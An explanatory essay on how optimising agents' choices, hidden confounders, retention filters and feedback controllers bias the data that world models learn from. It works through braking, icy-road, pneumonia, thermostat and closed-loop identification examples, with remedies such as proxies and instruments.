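# Selection effects in the data used to train world models, and how optimising agents distort the record

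## World models and the records they learn from

A world model is a learned simulator, a program that takes a situation and an action and predicts what follows. It might produce the next second of video from camera images of a table and a command to close a robot's gripper, or the next hour of a patient's vital signs from earlier readings and a drug dose. Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that living things carry "working models" of their surroundings and try actions out in them before acting. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces present systems back to that proposal. Engineers use the term "digital twin" for a simulator of one particular real process, such as the behaviour of a given make of car.

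*World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form in which a world model takes the present state, a sequence of planned actions and sometimes an instruction in words, and outputs a probability distribution over the states that come next. A state can be an image, a list of physical quantities or a compressed code that the model has learned. Hou and colleagues do not count a video generator as a world model if its output merely looks plausible, because the predicted future has to change in the right way when the action changes. Some models do not take actions as input. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), these models average over whatever behaviour the training data contain. This limits their use for planning.

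*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) sorts applications of world models by who uses the prediction. A planner runs the model forward under several candidate actions and picks the one with the best predicted result. A developer can test a policy (a rule for choosing actions) inside the model before running it on real equipment. The model can also generate training examples, such as dangerous road situations that logs from real cars seldom contain. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing safety claims on a world model, with a verifier proving that an AI system meets a written specification relative to that model.

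*WoVR+* (2026) uses a learned robot simulator in two of these ways. Its developers took two policies that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, and ran each on three tasks, 120 times in the simulator and 120 times on the real robot. Across the six policy-task pairs, the simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.97. This is impressive, but it comes from only six points, and a simulator that overestimated every success rate by twenty percentage points would have a correlation of 1. The developers also trained a simulator on 500 runs, used it to generate 512 synthetic runs, and kept the 480 successful ones to train a policy.

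Most world models learn from records of people or AI systems pursuing a goal, such as operators steering robot arms, doctors treating patients, drivers trying to get home and AI agents filling in web forms. Each of these is an optimising agent, meaning a person, organisation or AI system that chooses its actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. The behaviour policy, written π, is the rule by which the agents behind a dataset chose their actions. The data contain the pairings of situation and action that π produced, and *AnyGoal* (2026) observes that these are not the results of arbitrary interventions in each situation.

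### Seeing an action and imposing one

"What happens after action a?" can mean two things. The observational prediction, P(Y | A=a), is the outcome Y to expect in recorded cases where the agent chose a. The interventional prediction, written P(Y | do(a)) in the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is the outcome to expect if somebody imposed a, whatever the agent would have chosen. A planner needs the interventional prediction because it will set the action itself.

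*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) uses an example about braking to show how the two differ. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but sends a car with old pads into a skid. Drivers know how old their pads are, and those with old pads tend to avoid braking hard, but the log does not include pad age.

In an invented example, half of 1,000 cars have new brake pads and half have old ones. Hard braking stops a car safely 90% of the time with new pads and 40% of the time with old ones. Of the 500 drivers with new pads, 450 brake hard, and 405 of them stop safely. Of the 500 with old pads, only 50 brake hard, and 20 of them stop safely. The log holds 500 cases of hard braking with 425 safe stops, so P(stop | A=hard) is 85%. If a controller made every car brake hard, P(stop | do(hard)) would be 65%, the average of 90% and 40%.

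Cornish and colleagues give a name to the standard that a simulator would have to meet for planning. A simulator is *interventionally correct* if, for (almost) every starting point x₀ and every sequence of actions a = (a₁, …, aₙ),

distribution of X̂(x₀, a) = distribution of X(a) given X₀ = x₀.

Here X̂(x₀, a) is the simulator's output when it starts from x₀ and receives the actions a, and X(a) is what the real process would do under those same actions. Over many runs from the same starting point with the same actions, the simulator's results should have the same distribution as the real results would have if somebody imposed those actions. The simulator need not predict any single run, because the process involves chance. The distributions must match for every available action, including actions that the recorded agents avoided.

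Developers usually test a model on held-out records, which are data set aside before training. In the braking case, this test favours the wrong model. The held-out drivers know as much about their brake pads as the drivers in the training data, so hard braking works in 85% of the held-out cases too. A model that predicts 85% has an expected squared error of 0.1275 on these cases, while a model that predicts 65%, the correct figure under intervention, has a higher error of 0.1675. Adding a million more such records would only make the 85% estimate more precise.

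The general reason is that training and held-out records come from one distribution, and different worlds can share that distribution. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, lists three conditions under which the observational prediction equals the interventional one:

- Consistency: the outcome recorded after action a is the outcome that imposing a would have produced.
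- Conditional exchangeability: among cases with the same recorded history, the agent's choice carries no further information about how each action would turn out.
- Positivity: in every situation of interest, the agents had some chance of taking every action of interest.

Yu proves that without positivity, two worlds can generate exactly the same records even though an untried action has different effects in each. Without exchangeability, the same can happen even for actions that the agents took often. No score computed from the records can distinguish two such worlds. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) attribute the problem to a mismatch between planning, which requires predicting what would happen under another action, and training, in which the model learns to predict what happened next in the log.

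The gap does not always arise. Cornish and colleagues allow that in some low-level physics and engineering settings the recorded state and the action may fully determine what comes next, which leaves no room for a hidden influence. In a randomised trial, the experimenter's procedure picks the action, so the choice does not depend on anyone's private knowledge. A rich record also helps, because *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) requires only that the relevant common causes be recorded or inferable from the record. If the log included cabin sound and old pads squealed, a model might infer pad age. But Cornish and colleagues think these conditions will seldom hold for typical data from processes with chance in them, and they show that without some such assumption no quantity of records is enough to certify a simulator as interventionally correct.

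### The tablets at Samothrace

The braking log is misleading even though every entry is accurate and none has been removed. A record can also mislead because most of its entries were never made, as in a much older example from Cicero's *On the Nature of the Gods*, a dialogue of 45 BC. Diagoras, known as the atheist, was on the island of Samothrace when a friend pointed to the votive pictures of people who had survived violent storms as evidence of how many the gods had saved in answer to prayer. Diagoras agreed that the pictures showed those who had been saved, and asked "where are those painted who were shipwrecked?"

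(Not everyone gives Diagoras the credit. Diogenes Laertius, in a passage that *Wisdom from the Early Cynics, Diogenes 40* (2026) reproduces, assigns the remark to Diogenes the Cynic and adds that others assign it to Diagoras. In that version there would have been far more offerings if the people who were not saved had also set them up.)

Suppose 1,000 sailors pray in a storm, 300 survive, and every survivor dedicates a tablet. The sanctuary then holds 300 tablets, and the survival rate among the people on them is 100%. It would still be 100% if 30 or 900 had survived. Because this rate is the same whatever effect prayer has, it is no evidence about prayer. The sanctuary also has no tablets from sailors who survived without praying, so the friend has no one to compare the praying sailors with.

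A selection effect is a difference between the data and the world caused by how cases entered the data. The forum essay *Categorizing Selection Effects* calls such errors structural and contrasts them with measurement errors, which often average out as data accumulate. More data from a skewed process produce more confidence in the same wrong answer. The braking log also fits the definition, because its cases of hard braking came from drivers who knew their pads were good.

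### How a dataset comes about

One formula has room for both examples. Let s be the recorded situation, u the hidden information, a the action, s' the result and o the record that somebody or something makes of the result. The distribution of cases in the dataset is then, up to a constant,

p(s,u) π(a|s,u) T(s'|s,a,u) M(o|s',a) K(s,a,o).

The constant rescales the product so that the probabilities of the surviving cases add up to one. The factors run in the order in which a record comes about:

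- p(s,u) is how often each combination of recorded situation and hidden information arises.
- π(a|s,u) is the behaviour policy, the probability that the agent takes action a given everything it knows, whether or not the record includes it.
- T(s'|s,a,u) is the way the world responds, the probability of each result once the agent has acted.
- M(o|s',a) is the recording process, which turns what happened into what somebody writes down.
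- K(s,a,o) is the retention rule, the probability that a record, once made, stays in the dataset.

Developers want the model to learn T. The standard mathematics of an agent in an environment, which the Shanghai team also uses, has a counterpart of T, the "transition kernel", and of M, the "observation model". It has no counterpart of K, because K is a fact about a dataset rather than the environment.

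Strictly, a model that never sees u can learn only an average of T over the hidden information, and everything depends on the weights in that average. The interventional prediction weights each value of u by how common it is in the situation:

P(s' | s, do(a)) = Σᵤ p(u|s) T(s'|s,a,u).

Records of action a, even if M copies every result faithfully and K keeps every record, use different weights:

P(s' | s, A=a) = Σᵤ p(u|s,a) T(s'|s,a,u), where p(u|s,a) is proportional to p(u|s) π(a|s,u).

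So the agent's own policy affects the estimate of how the world works. In the braking example, T is the same in both lines, 90% on new pads and 40% on old. The weight on new pads is 0.5 in the upper line, because half the fleet has them, and 0.9 in the lower line, because 450 of the 500 hard brakers have them. The higher weight raises the answer from 65% to 85%.

The formula also implies that fitting the records would be harmless if the agents chose using only s, or s and a coin toss, and tried every action of interest in every situation of interest, if M copied the result faithfully, and if K did not depend on the outcome. An optimising agent has some reason to break each of these conditions.

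An optimising agent breaks the conditions on π by being good at its job. A competent driver uses everything the driver knows, logged or not, and avoids actions that look bad. An agent that writes its own record, or answers to whoever reads it, also has an incentive to distort the recording process. A driver might report a skid as a slow stop, or a hospital with a waiting-time target might start the clock later. K is usually higher for successes, because people prefer to keep them. *WoVR+* deliberately filtered synthetic runs for success and concluded that the filtered examples were useful but incomplete training material. At Samothrace, if each voyage counts as leaving a report, K was zero for every report of a drowning.

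Once people act on a model's predictions, the model becomes part of the behaviour policy that generates later data. It can also change p(s,u). Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles as they get used to them. If they do, a million safe miles logged while those drivers were still wary would no longer represent current traffic.

### By-product and intent

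The drivers with worn pads would avoid hard braking even if the car kept no log, so the skew in the data is a by-product of competent driving rather than an attempt to mislead. By contrast, a fleet operator who knows that a regulator will build a simulator from the logs might send only freshly serviced cars on the logged routes, in order to influence what the regulator believes. A commenter on *Categorizing Selection Effects* suggested the name "adversarial selection" for such cases, where someone shows you an observation because they expect to gain from the belief it will lead you to.

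The line between the two is not always clear. A salesperson who logs lost deals as "postponed" means to mislead a manager, and has probably never thought about the forecasting model that will later learn from the entries, so the entry is intentional but the model's error is a side effect. Still, most cases can be classified by asking whether the agent would have behaved differently if nobody were going to read the record, and the answer affects what a remedy can achieve.

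By-product skew doesn't change in response to an analyst's correction. If the fleet begins to log pad age, the careful drivers carry on as before, and the analyst can estimate the effect of hard braking separately for new and old pads. But an operator who wants favourable results from the simulator has a reason to react. Once pad age is in the log, the operator can discard the records of bad trips instead, which moves the skew from π to K. Intended skew also has a predictable direction, towards whatever the agent would like the reader to think, whereas by-product skew can make an action look better or worse than it is.

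None of the five factors represents motive. Drivers who brake hard only on new pads produce the same π, and the same log, whether they fear a skid or want the car to look good. An investigator needs evidence from outside the dataset to tell these motives apart, starting with what the agents knew about who would read it.

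## Choices based on information the record omits

The braking log exaggerated how well one action works. A log can also put two actions in the wrong order, so that a planner picks the worse one. Suppose that roads are icy half the time, that drivers can see the ice, and that the log holds only the speed of each trip and whether it ended in a crash. Ice is then a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that influences both the action and the outcome. Drivers go fast on 10% of icy trips and 90% of dry ones. Over 10,000 trips this gives:

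| Road and speed | Trips | Crash rate | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice, fast | 500 | 40% | 200 |
| Ice, slow | 4,500 | 10% | 450 |
| Dry, fast | 4,500 | 2% | 90 |
| Dry, slow | 500 | 1% | 5 |

Going fast is more dangerous on both surfaces, but the log doesn't record the surface. It contains 5,000 fast trips with 290 crashes (5.8%) and 5,000 slow trips with 455 crashes (9.1%), so a model fitted to it predicts that fast driving is safer. If somebody assigned speeds regardless of surface, half of the trips at each speed would be on ice. The crash rate would then be 21% for fast driving (the average of 40% and 2%) and 5.5% for slow driving (the average of 10% and 1%).

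A planner that relies on the fitted model makes every car go fast, and the model predicts a crash rate of 5.8%. The actual rate is 21%, nearly three times the 7.45% rate of the drivers whose trips the model was fitted to.

When the hidden variable has only two values, the error has a simple form:

P(crash | A=a) − P(crash | do(a)) = [P(ice | a) − P(ice)] × [crash rate(ice, a) − crash rate(dry, a)].

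For fast driving this is (0.1 − 0.5) × (40 − 2), or −15.2 percentage points. For slow driving it is (0.9 − 0.5) × (10 − 1), or +3.6 percentage points. The first bracket measures how much a driver's choice reveals about the road, and the second measures how much the road matters once the driver has chosen. Neither error depends on the number of trips, so more data would not reduce them.

The left bracket grows as the drivers get better at their job. Let q be the share of icy trips that they drive fast, and suppose they drive fast on a share 1 − q of dry trips:

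| q | Log's crash rate, fast | Log's crash rate, slow | Drivers' own crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21.0% | 5.5% | 13.25% |
| 25% | 11.5% | 7.75% | 9.63% |
| 10% | 5.8% | 9.1% | 7.45% |
| 0% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 6.0% |

Drivers who ignored the ice would crash the most, but their log would be accurate. The ranking flips once q falls below about 17%, and speeding looks best in the log left by the most careful drivers.

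### Different worlds with the same records

Even a cleverer learner couldn't work out from the log alone that something like ice exists, because a second world can produce the same log. In that world the surface makes no difference, drivers choose their speed at random, and fast driving really does lower the crash rate from 9.1% to 5.8% (say, because other cars run into slow ones). The learner receives the same records in both worlds, so it must give the same answer in both.

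On the icy roads, driving fast leads to 15.5 more crashes per 100 trips than driving slowly, while in the second world driving slowly leads to 3.3 more than driving fast. A learner that recommends fast driving with probability p should therefore expect 15.5p avoidable crashes per 100 trips in the first world and 3.3(1 − p) in the second. The best compromise is p ≈ 0.18, which leaves 2.7 avoidable crashes per 100 trips in either world, however many trips are logged.

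Yu uses a fair coin to prove that a hidden confounder can make two different environments produce the same records. The demonstrator sees the coin, Z, which the record omits, and always picks the action A = Z. The outcome is Y = A in one environment and Y = Z in the other. In both environments, half the records show action 0 with outcome 0, and half show action 1 with outcome 1. If somebody imposes action 1, the outcome is always 1 in the first environment but is 1 only half the time in the second.

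Yu also gives a bound on regret, the shortfall from the best available choice. The proof involves an action that the demonstrators never took, which is a gap in coverage rather than a hidden confounder, but the reasoning is the same as for the two road worlds. The familiar action always yields ½, while the untried one yields 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The records are the same in both. A learner that picks the untried action with probability p has a regret of (1 − p)/2 in the first environment and p/2 in the second, so any method has a worst-case regret of at least ¼. Copying the demonstrators has a worst-case regret of ½. A learner that has seen one trial of the untried action can tell which environment it is in and reach zero regret.

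One trial is enough there because Yu's outcomes involve no chance. On the roads, a single imposed fast trip that ends safely proves little, since 79% of such trips end safely in the icy world and 94% in the other. A hundred imposed fast trips would be much more informative, because we would expect about 21 crashes in the icy world and 6 in the other.

Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, prove a version for systems whose parts affect one another linearly. Under intervention, even the best predictor fitted to observations has a squared error of at least the square of a bias. This bias is again the strength of the hidden influence multiplied by the shift in the hidden variable when somebody imposes the action. When they raised the strength of the influence from 0 to 1 in a simulated system, the squared error of the observational model rose from 0.043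 to 16.309, while a model given the true causal structure stayed at 0.040. Developers don't have the true structure in practice, so this comparison shows the size of the bias rather than what a causal method would achieve. The difference between the two models also widened, from 1.259 to 4.764, when they had to predict further ahead.

### Pneumonia patients and simulated shoppers

The best-known real case comes from a mid-1990s project across several institutions, which tested machine learning for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the methods produced readable rules, including a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

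The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than average. Without hospital care, they would have been at much higher risk. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the treatment that kept their death rate low.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset they scored 0.86 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. The project's members still rejected the networks because they could have fixed the asthma problem but could not see what similar patterns a network had learned. For example, doctors may also have treated pregnant women aggressively, in which case a network would have recommended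 sending them home.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more accurate but still readable model to the records of 14,199 of these patients, with 46 features for each. It scored best of the five methods they compared on held-out patients, but it also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk too, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

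This case differs slightly from the icy road because none of the 46 features is the treatment, so the model predicts who dies under the care that doctors were already giving. Caruana (2022), in slides for a talk on black-box models, calls the unrepaired model correct for actuarial use and good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen if care continues as before. It needs repair before anybody uses it to decide on treatment. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, warn of a related danger in records that omit a patient's move to comfort care. Doctors withdraw treatment when a patient makes this move, and a system trained without that context may recommend withdrawal as if it were ordinary medical care.

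Language models can make the same mistake when researchers use them to simulate people. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked a small GPT-4-class model to act as a customer and say whether it would buy each of 40 grocery products, at eleven prices from zero to twice the normal price. When they put similar questions to 1,000 people, demand fell as the price rose. The simulated demand first rose and then fell, even with the zero price excluded.

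To find out why, Gui and Toubia had the model fill in details the prompt left open. When they raised the product's price, the model also raised the price the customer had paid last time and the price of a competing product. This is a sensible description of shops, which tend to charge more where their competitors do. But the researchers had set the price themselves and wanted everything else to stay the same. The model had estimated P(Y | A=a) when they wanted P(Y | do(a)).

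Adding demographic details to the prompt helped but did not fully solve the problem, and Gui and Toubia warn that each added detail can influence the simulated decision too much. Telling the model about the design of the experiment improved the results for every model they tested. So a model can sometimes answer the interventional question better if the prompt makes clear that the price is an intervention. This works only if the training data contain enough information to answer the question, and the icy-road log does not.

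### Whether richer observations solve the problem

One possible remedy is to record more. World models increasingly train on video and dense sensor data, and a camera on the car would have recorded the ice. If the log included the road surface, an analyst could treat it like pad age in the braking log, estimate the crash rates on each surface separately, and average them with equal weights to get the correct 21% and 5.5%.

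The record can still omit things that affect the outcome, as long as the agents did not act on them. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) applies this condition to robots that push objects whose mass and friction nobody has recorded. If the robot based its pushes only on the recorded history, then among cases with the same history, a heavy block is equally likely whichever push it chose.

This favours logs from AI controllers, because a developer can store every input the controller received, whereas a person's inputs are harder to record. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026), which draws on more than 200,000 hours of people steering robots, reports that an operator may choose an action using something outside the view of the robot's cameras. In one test, a robot had to choose which arm to use. Policies trained on ordinary demonstrations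 picked the correct arm 50% of the time, which is chance. The figure rose to 100% when the demonstrations included an active visual search, so that the recorded video showed the reason for the choice.

*Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations* (2026) instead limited the operator to the live picture from the robot's own camera while collecting 20,000 samples. All the policies the researchers evaluated did substantially better than policies trained on data from better-informed operators, even though the restricted operators may have made worse choices. Both experiments trained robots to copy actions rather than predict results, but a world model also needs a record that contains whatever drove the choice.

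Partial information can leave most of the error in place. Suppose a roadside sensor reads "freezing" on 80% of icy trips and 20% of dry ones. An analyst who compares fast and slow trips separately for each reading, and then averages, gets 8.4% for fast driving and 8.5% for slow. Although the sensor is right 80% of the time, using it removes only about a sixth of the error, and the ranking is still narrowly wrong. Similarly, in simulations by Song and Cai, the observational model's extra error fell from 0.254 to 0.132 but did not disappear as the recorded variables became better stand-ins for the hidden one.

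Adding some variables to the record makes a model worse. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) includes a four-legged robot in a maze with gusts of wind that no sensor measures directly. The wind pushes the robot and disturbs its compass, and the effect on the compass can change between the expert's maze and the learner's. The paper's causal methods leave out the compass and navigate by position, joint angles and velocities. Extra variables also give a model more correlations to mistake for causal links. Resani and Shi trained models on a simulated system in which three irrelevant variables moved with the action because of a hidden common cause. One model, which could let the action enter through only a few variables, chose an irrelevant one in every test case.

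Recording everything the agents used ensures conditional exchangeability, one of Yu's three conditions, but makes positivity (some chance of every action in every situation) harder to meet. An agent that always takes the best action, given what it knows, takes only one action in each fully described situation. In the icy-road example, the estimate for fast driving on ice depends on the 500 trips where somebody took the risk. If all the drivers had been careful, the log would contain no such trips, and readers could see this from the new column for the surface.

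Competent agents make the two conditions hard to meet together, because a record detailed enough to explain every choice leaves little variation to learn from. The exception is when agents also vary for reasons unrelated to the result, such as a coin toss or a speed camera on one of two otherwise similar roads. I expect this lack of variation to be the harder obstacle for video-trained world models, since even a camera good enough to show the ice can't record the trips that sensible drivers never made.

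Recording the confounder may not be enough, even when actions still vary somewhat for a given value of it. *IADD-TR* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving car that accelerates near its starting point and brakes near its destination. Although the record includes the car's position, a model with few examples of braking early or accelerating late can still associate braking with being far along the road, and predict that braking moves the car forward.

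Yu's remaining condition, consistency, requires the imposed action to be the same as the recorded one. A driver recorded as going "fast" slows down before a bend, so a controller that holds 100 km/h through the bend takes a different action under the same label. Adding a road-surface sensor will not correct for this difference.

### Correcting for what the record omits

An analyst can get much better estimates from an imperfect sensor by treating its reading as a noisy measurement of ice rather than as the ice itself. In the log, the sensor reads "freezing" on 26% of fast trips. If a share x of all fast trips were on ice, the figure should be 0.8x + 0.2(1 − x), so x is 10%. Among the fast trips that crashed, 61.4% have a "freezing" reading, so by the same equation 69% of those crashes were on ice. That is 200 crashes on 500 icy fast trips, a crash rate of 40%. The same steps recover the other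 three crash rates, which then give the correct 21% and 5.5%.

The analyst has to know the sensor's error rates, and the sensor's readings must depend only on the ice, not on the speed or the crash. The calculation also divides by 0.8 − 0.2, the difference in the sensor's behaviour between the two surfaces. If the sensor is weak, dividing by this small difference magnifies random errors in the data, and if the sensor behaves the same on both surfaces, the difference is zero and the calculation is impossible.

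*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) applies proximal inference, a more elaborate form of this idea, to planning. An expert sees both the state of a system and a context that the dataset omits. The dataset records only states, actions and rewards (numbers that score each step). A planner needs a model of what happens next and a model of the reward, and the method treats them differently.

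For what happens next, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos fit the observational prediction P(s' | s, A=a), so this half of the model keeps the bias from the icy-road log. The correction applies to the reward. Its proxies for the hidden context are the patient's, or the system's, own earlier and present observations. At each step k the method computes a matrix from recorded quantities,

Wₖ = P(Yₖ | Yₖ₋₁, aₖ)⁻¹ · P(Yₖ, yₖ₋₁ | Yₖ₋₂, aₖ₋₁),

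where Y is the recorded observation. The inverse does the job that division by 0.6 did for the sensor. Multiplying these matrices together, along with the recorded rewards and the new policy's action probabilities, gives the distribution of rewards under the new policy without any term for the context.

The inverse exists only if past observations carry enough information about the present context. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos note that this fails when the context is drawn afresh at every step. A patient's frailty lasts from hour to hour, so earlier readings help to estimate it, but when a driver meets a new patch of road every minute, earlier observations may carry no information about the current patch.

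The method was tested on a simulated intensive care unit. Each patient is in one of four states, from stable to critical, and a doctor chooses one of three treatment intensities every hour for nine hours. Each patient also has a fixed risk profile, high or low, which the doctor knows and the dataset omits. The doctor treats high-risk patients more aggressively. A policy planned with the corrected model earned about 1.4% more reward than one planned with a naive model, averaged over 1,000 simulated episodes. The naive model predicted one step ahead well, but its errors built up, and from the second step on the corrected model's errors were consistently smaller.

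This is modest support. The proof inverts a matrix that relates the previous observation to each combination of state and context. The simulation has four possible observations and eight combinations, and an eight-by-four matrix has no inverse, so strictly the proof does not cover the experiment. It is also hard to attribute the smaller prediction errors to the reward correction alone, because the correction leaves the transition model's target unchanged. Fitting the two parts jointly may be responsible. The comparison included an ideal model that sees the risk profile, but Venkatesh and Malikopoulos do not give the reward it earned, so it is difficult to say how much of the possible improvement the 1.4% represents.

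## Controllers that hide cause and effect

In the icy-road log, careful drivers made the more dangerous speed look safer. An agent that is good at holding something steady can make its own actions look as if they have no effect.

Economists know this problem as Milton Friedman's thermostat. In *The Fed's Thermostat*, Friedman (2003) compared US inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room with no thermostat, and inflation afterwards to that of the same room with a reasonably good one. The thermostat stood for better policy at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. From 1988 to 1997, velocity (the rate at which money changes hands) was rising, and the Fed held money growth to 3.2% a year. When velocity fell, the Fed raised money growth to 7.5%. Inflation stayed low and fairly stable throughout.

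Friedman meant this as praise and drew no statistical lesson from it. But an analyst who had only the figures would find that money growth more than doubled while inflation barely moved. The natural conclusion would be that money growth does not affect inflation, whereas Friedman believed that the changes in money growth kept inflation steady.

### The algebra of a thermostat

Measure each temperature as a difference from its average, and measure heating by the number of degrees it adds to the room. Then

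indoor = outdoor + heating + noise,

and the true effect of heating is +1. Suppose the thermostat offsets 90% of every change outdoors, so that heating = −0.9 × outdoor. When it gets 10 degrees colder outside, the heating rises by 9 degrees and the room cools by 1.

If the log omits the outdoor temperature, all it shows is that the room is 1 degree cooler when the heating is 9 degrees higher. A regression of indoor temperature on heating therefore gives a slope of −1/9, or −0.11. For a thermostat that offsets a share k of each outdoor change,

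slope = cov(indoor, heating) / var(heating) = −k(1 − k) / k² = −(1 − k) / k.

The slope is −1 for k = 50%, −0.11 for k = 90% and 0 for a perfect offset. A planner that used the −0.11 slope would predict that cutting the heating by 9 degrees makes the room 1 degree warmer, but the room would get 9 degrees colder.

So far this is ordinary hidden confounding, with outdoor temperature in the role of the ice. But logging the outdoor temperature doesn't solve the problem if the heating is an exact function of it. Suppose an analyst fits indoor = a × outdoor + b × heating + noise. Since heating is always −0.9 × outdoor, this is the same as

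indoor = (a − 0.9b) × outdoor + noise,

and the records determine only that a − 0.9b = 0.1. The true values, a = 1 and b = 1, satisfy this. So do a = 0.1 and b = 0, which describe a well-insulated house with a broken heater. This is a failure of positivity, because each outdoor temperature occurs with only one level of heating.

Diabetes records come close to this case. Carbohydrates raise blood glucose and insulin lowers it, and patients usually inject insulin at meals roughly in proportion to the carbohydrates they eat. Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023), in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, trained two neural networks on six weeks of one patient's data. One network had an extra layer that processed insulin and carbohydrates according to known physiology. The other, without this layer, learned that insulin raises glucose, yet it was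 slightly more accurate on held-out data, with a typical error of 21.4 mg/dl against 21.7.

Prendin and colleagues then used each network to recommend extra insulin in simulated replays of five periods after meals. The network without the extra layer never recommended any. With the other network's recommendations, glucose was in the healthy range 80.7% of the time, up from 60.9%.

### Causes that leave no correlation

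Causal discovery tries to work out from data which variables affect which. Many of its methods assume faithfulness, which Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, sums up as "no causation without correlation". Under this assumption, the lack of a correlation is evidence that there is no causal link. Defenders of the assumption accept that two influences could cancel exactly, but consider this too unlikely a coincidence to matter.

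Kennaway replies that the cancellation in a control system is no coincidence, because the system exists to cancel disturbances. In one of Kennaway's simulations, a controller changes its output at a rate proportional to the error in the variable it controls. In terms of a heated room, the heating had a correlation of 0.002 with the indoor temperature, which it affects directly, and −0.999 with the outdoor temperature, which the controller did not measure.

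With this type of controller, heating and indoor temperature are uncorrelated over a long period, even when control is poor. The difference between the room's temperature and its target is proportional to the rate at which the heating changes, and any quantity x that stays within bounds is uncorrelated with its own rate of change over a long period. This is because x times its rate of change equals the rate of change of x²/2. The average of that product is the total change in x²/2 divided by the length of the period, so it approaches zero as the period gets longer.

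Recording most of the disturbance did not help much either. With a complete record, the sum of heating and outdoor temperature would have a correlation of 1 with the indoor temperature. When Kennaway left a tenth of the disturbance's variance unrecorded, the correlation fell to 0.132, because the unrecorded part was about seven times as large as the small variations in indoor temperature.

Even an experiment can mislead if the controller stays on. In another of Kennaway's examples, somebody puts a candle next to a thermostat. The thermostat stays at its usual temperature and the rest of the room gets colder, because the furnace runs less. This result correctly describes the candle's effect while the thermostat is running, but it would be a poor guide for somebody planning to switch the thermostat off.

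Kennaway concludes that no method that requires faithfulness can work on such systems. I think this is right, but methods that make other assumptions may still work, and control engineers have developed several.

### Learning a system while a controller runs it

In closed-loop identification, engineers estimate how a system responds to its inputs, using data gathered while a controller sets those inputs based on the system's behaviour. They often have no alternative, since an unstable system cannot run without a controller.

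Suppose the next state is A × state + B × action + noise, and the controller always chooses action = L × state. The next state is then (A + BL) × state + noise. *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2018) observes that data from such a controller reveal at best A + BL, not A and B separately. Likewise, the thermostat records determined only a − 0.9b.

Feedback data are sometimes enough to show how a controller's actions affect the system. For a standard family of linear models, Hu, Zachariah and colleagues (2025) show in *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* that this is possible if, roughly, the controller is complicated or slow enough relative to the system. For example, if a thermostat responds to the temperatures of the last few hours as well as the current one, two moments with the same current temperature can get different amounts of heating,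 and an analyst can compare them. This works only if the analyst has chosen the right form of model.

When the condition fails, an experimenter can add a probing signal d to the controller's choices. Hu and colleagues prove that this makes the system identifiable if the signal is persistently exciting of a high enough order. A signal is persistently exciting of order n if the n × n matrix of average products

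E[d(t−i) d(t−j)], for i, j = 1, …, n,

is positive definite, which means that no fixed weighted sum of n successive values is always zero. A constant extra degree of heating fails this test at n = 2, because the difference between successive values is always zero. It would reveal how much the room warms in total, but not how much of the warming arrives in the first hour and how much in the second. A fresh coin toss every hour passes the test for every n.

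### A coin toss as an instrument

Suppose the thermostat still offsets 90% of outdoor changes, but each day a coin toss adds or subtracts half a degree of heating, and the log includes the result, r. The estimate from ordinary regression hardly improves, because most of the variation in heating still comes from the weather. If the outdoor temperature has a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the slope goes from −0.11 to −0.10.

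The analyst should instead compare the two kinds of day. Cold days are equally likely to get heads or tails, so the weather averages out. The heating is 1 degree higher on heads days, and the room is on average 1 degree warmer. In symbols,

slope = cov(r, indoor) / cov(r, heating) = var(r) / var(r) = 1.

Statisticians call r an instrument, a variable that shifts the action, is unrelated to the hidden influences, and affects the outcome only through the action. With an instrument, the analyst can estimate the slope without a record of the outdoor temperature. If the noise has a standard deviation of half a degree, about 200 days of data would be enough to estimate the slope to within roughly 0.1, since the analyst knows exactly how much heating the coin added.

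Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to neural networks in *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*. They simulated a robot that a controller steers towards a target while a random force pushes it, and scored models on a scale where 100% is perfect and 0% is no better than predicting the average position. When the random force was weak, a standard network trained on the recorded inputs scored 86% with the controller running and −170% without it. The test with the controller running is easier because the controller also steers the robot as the model predicts it back to the target, which hides the model's errors.

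Meroi and colleagues also trained another type of network in two ways. Without the controller, it scored −28% when they trained it on the recorded inputs, and 64% when they trained it on the random force and used the known controller to work out the robot's own behaviour. The second method also worked better with measurement noise, which affects the controller's choices but not the random force. This method removes the bias completely in linear systems and reduces it in others. With a strong random force and no measurement noise, the two methods performed about equally well.

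### Forecasters that ignore the heating

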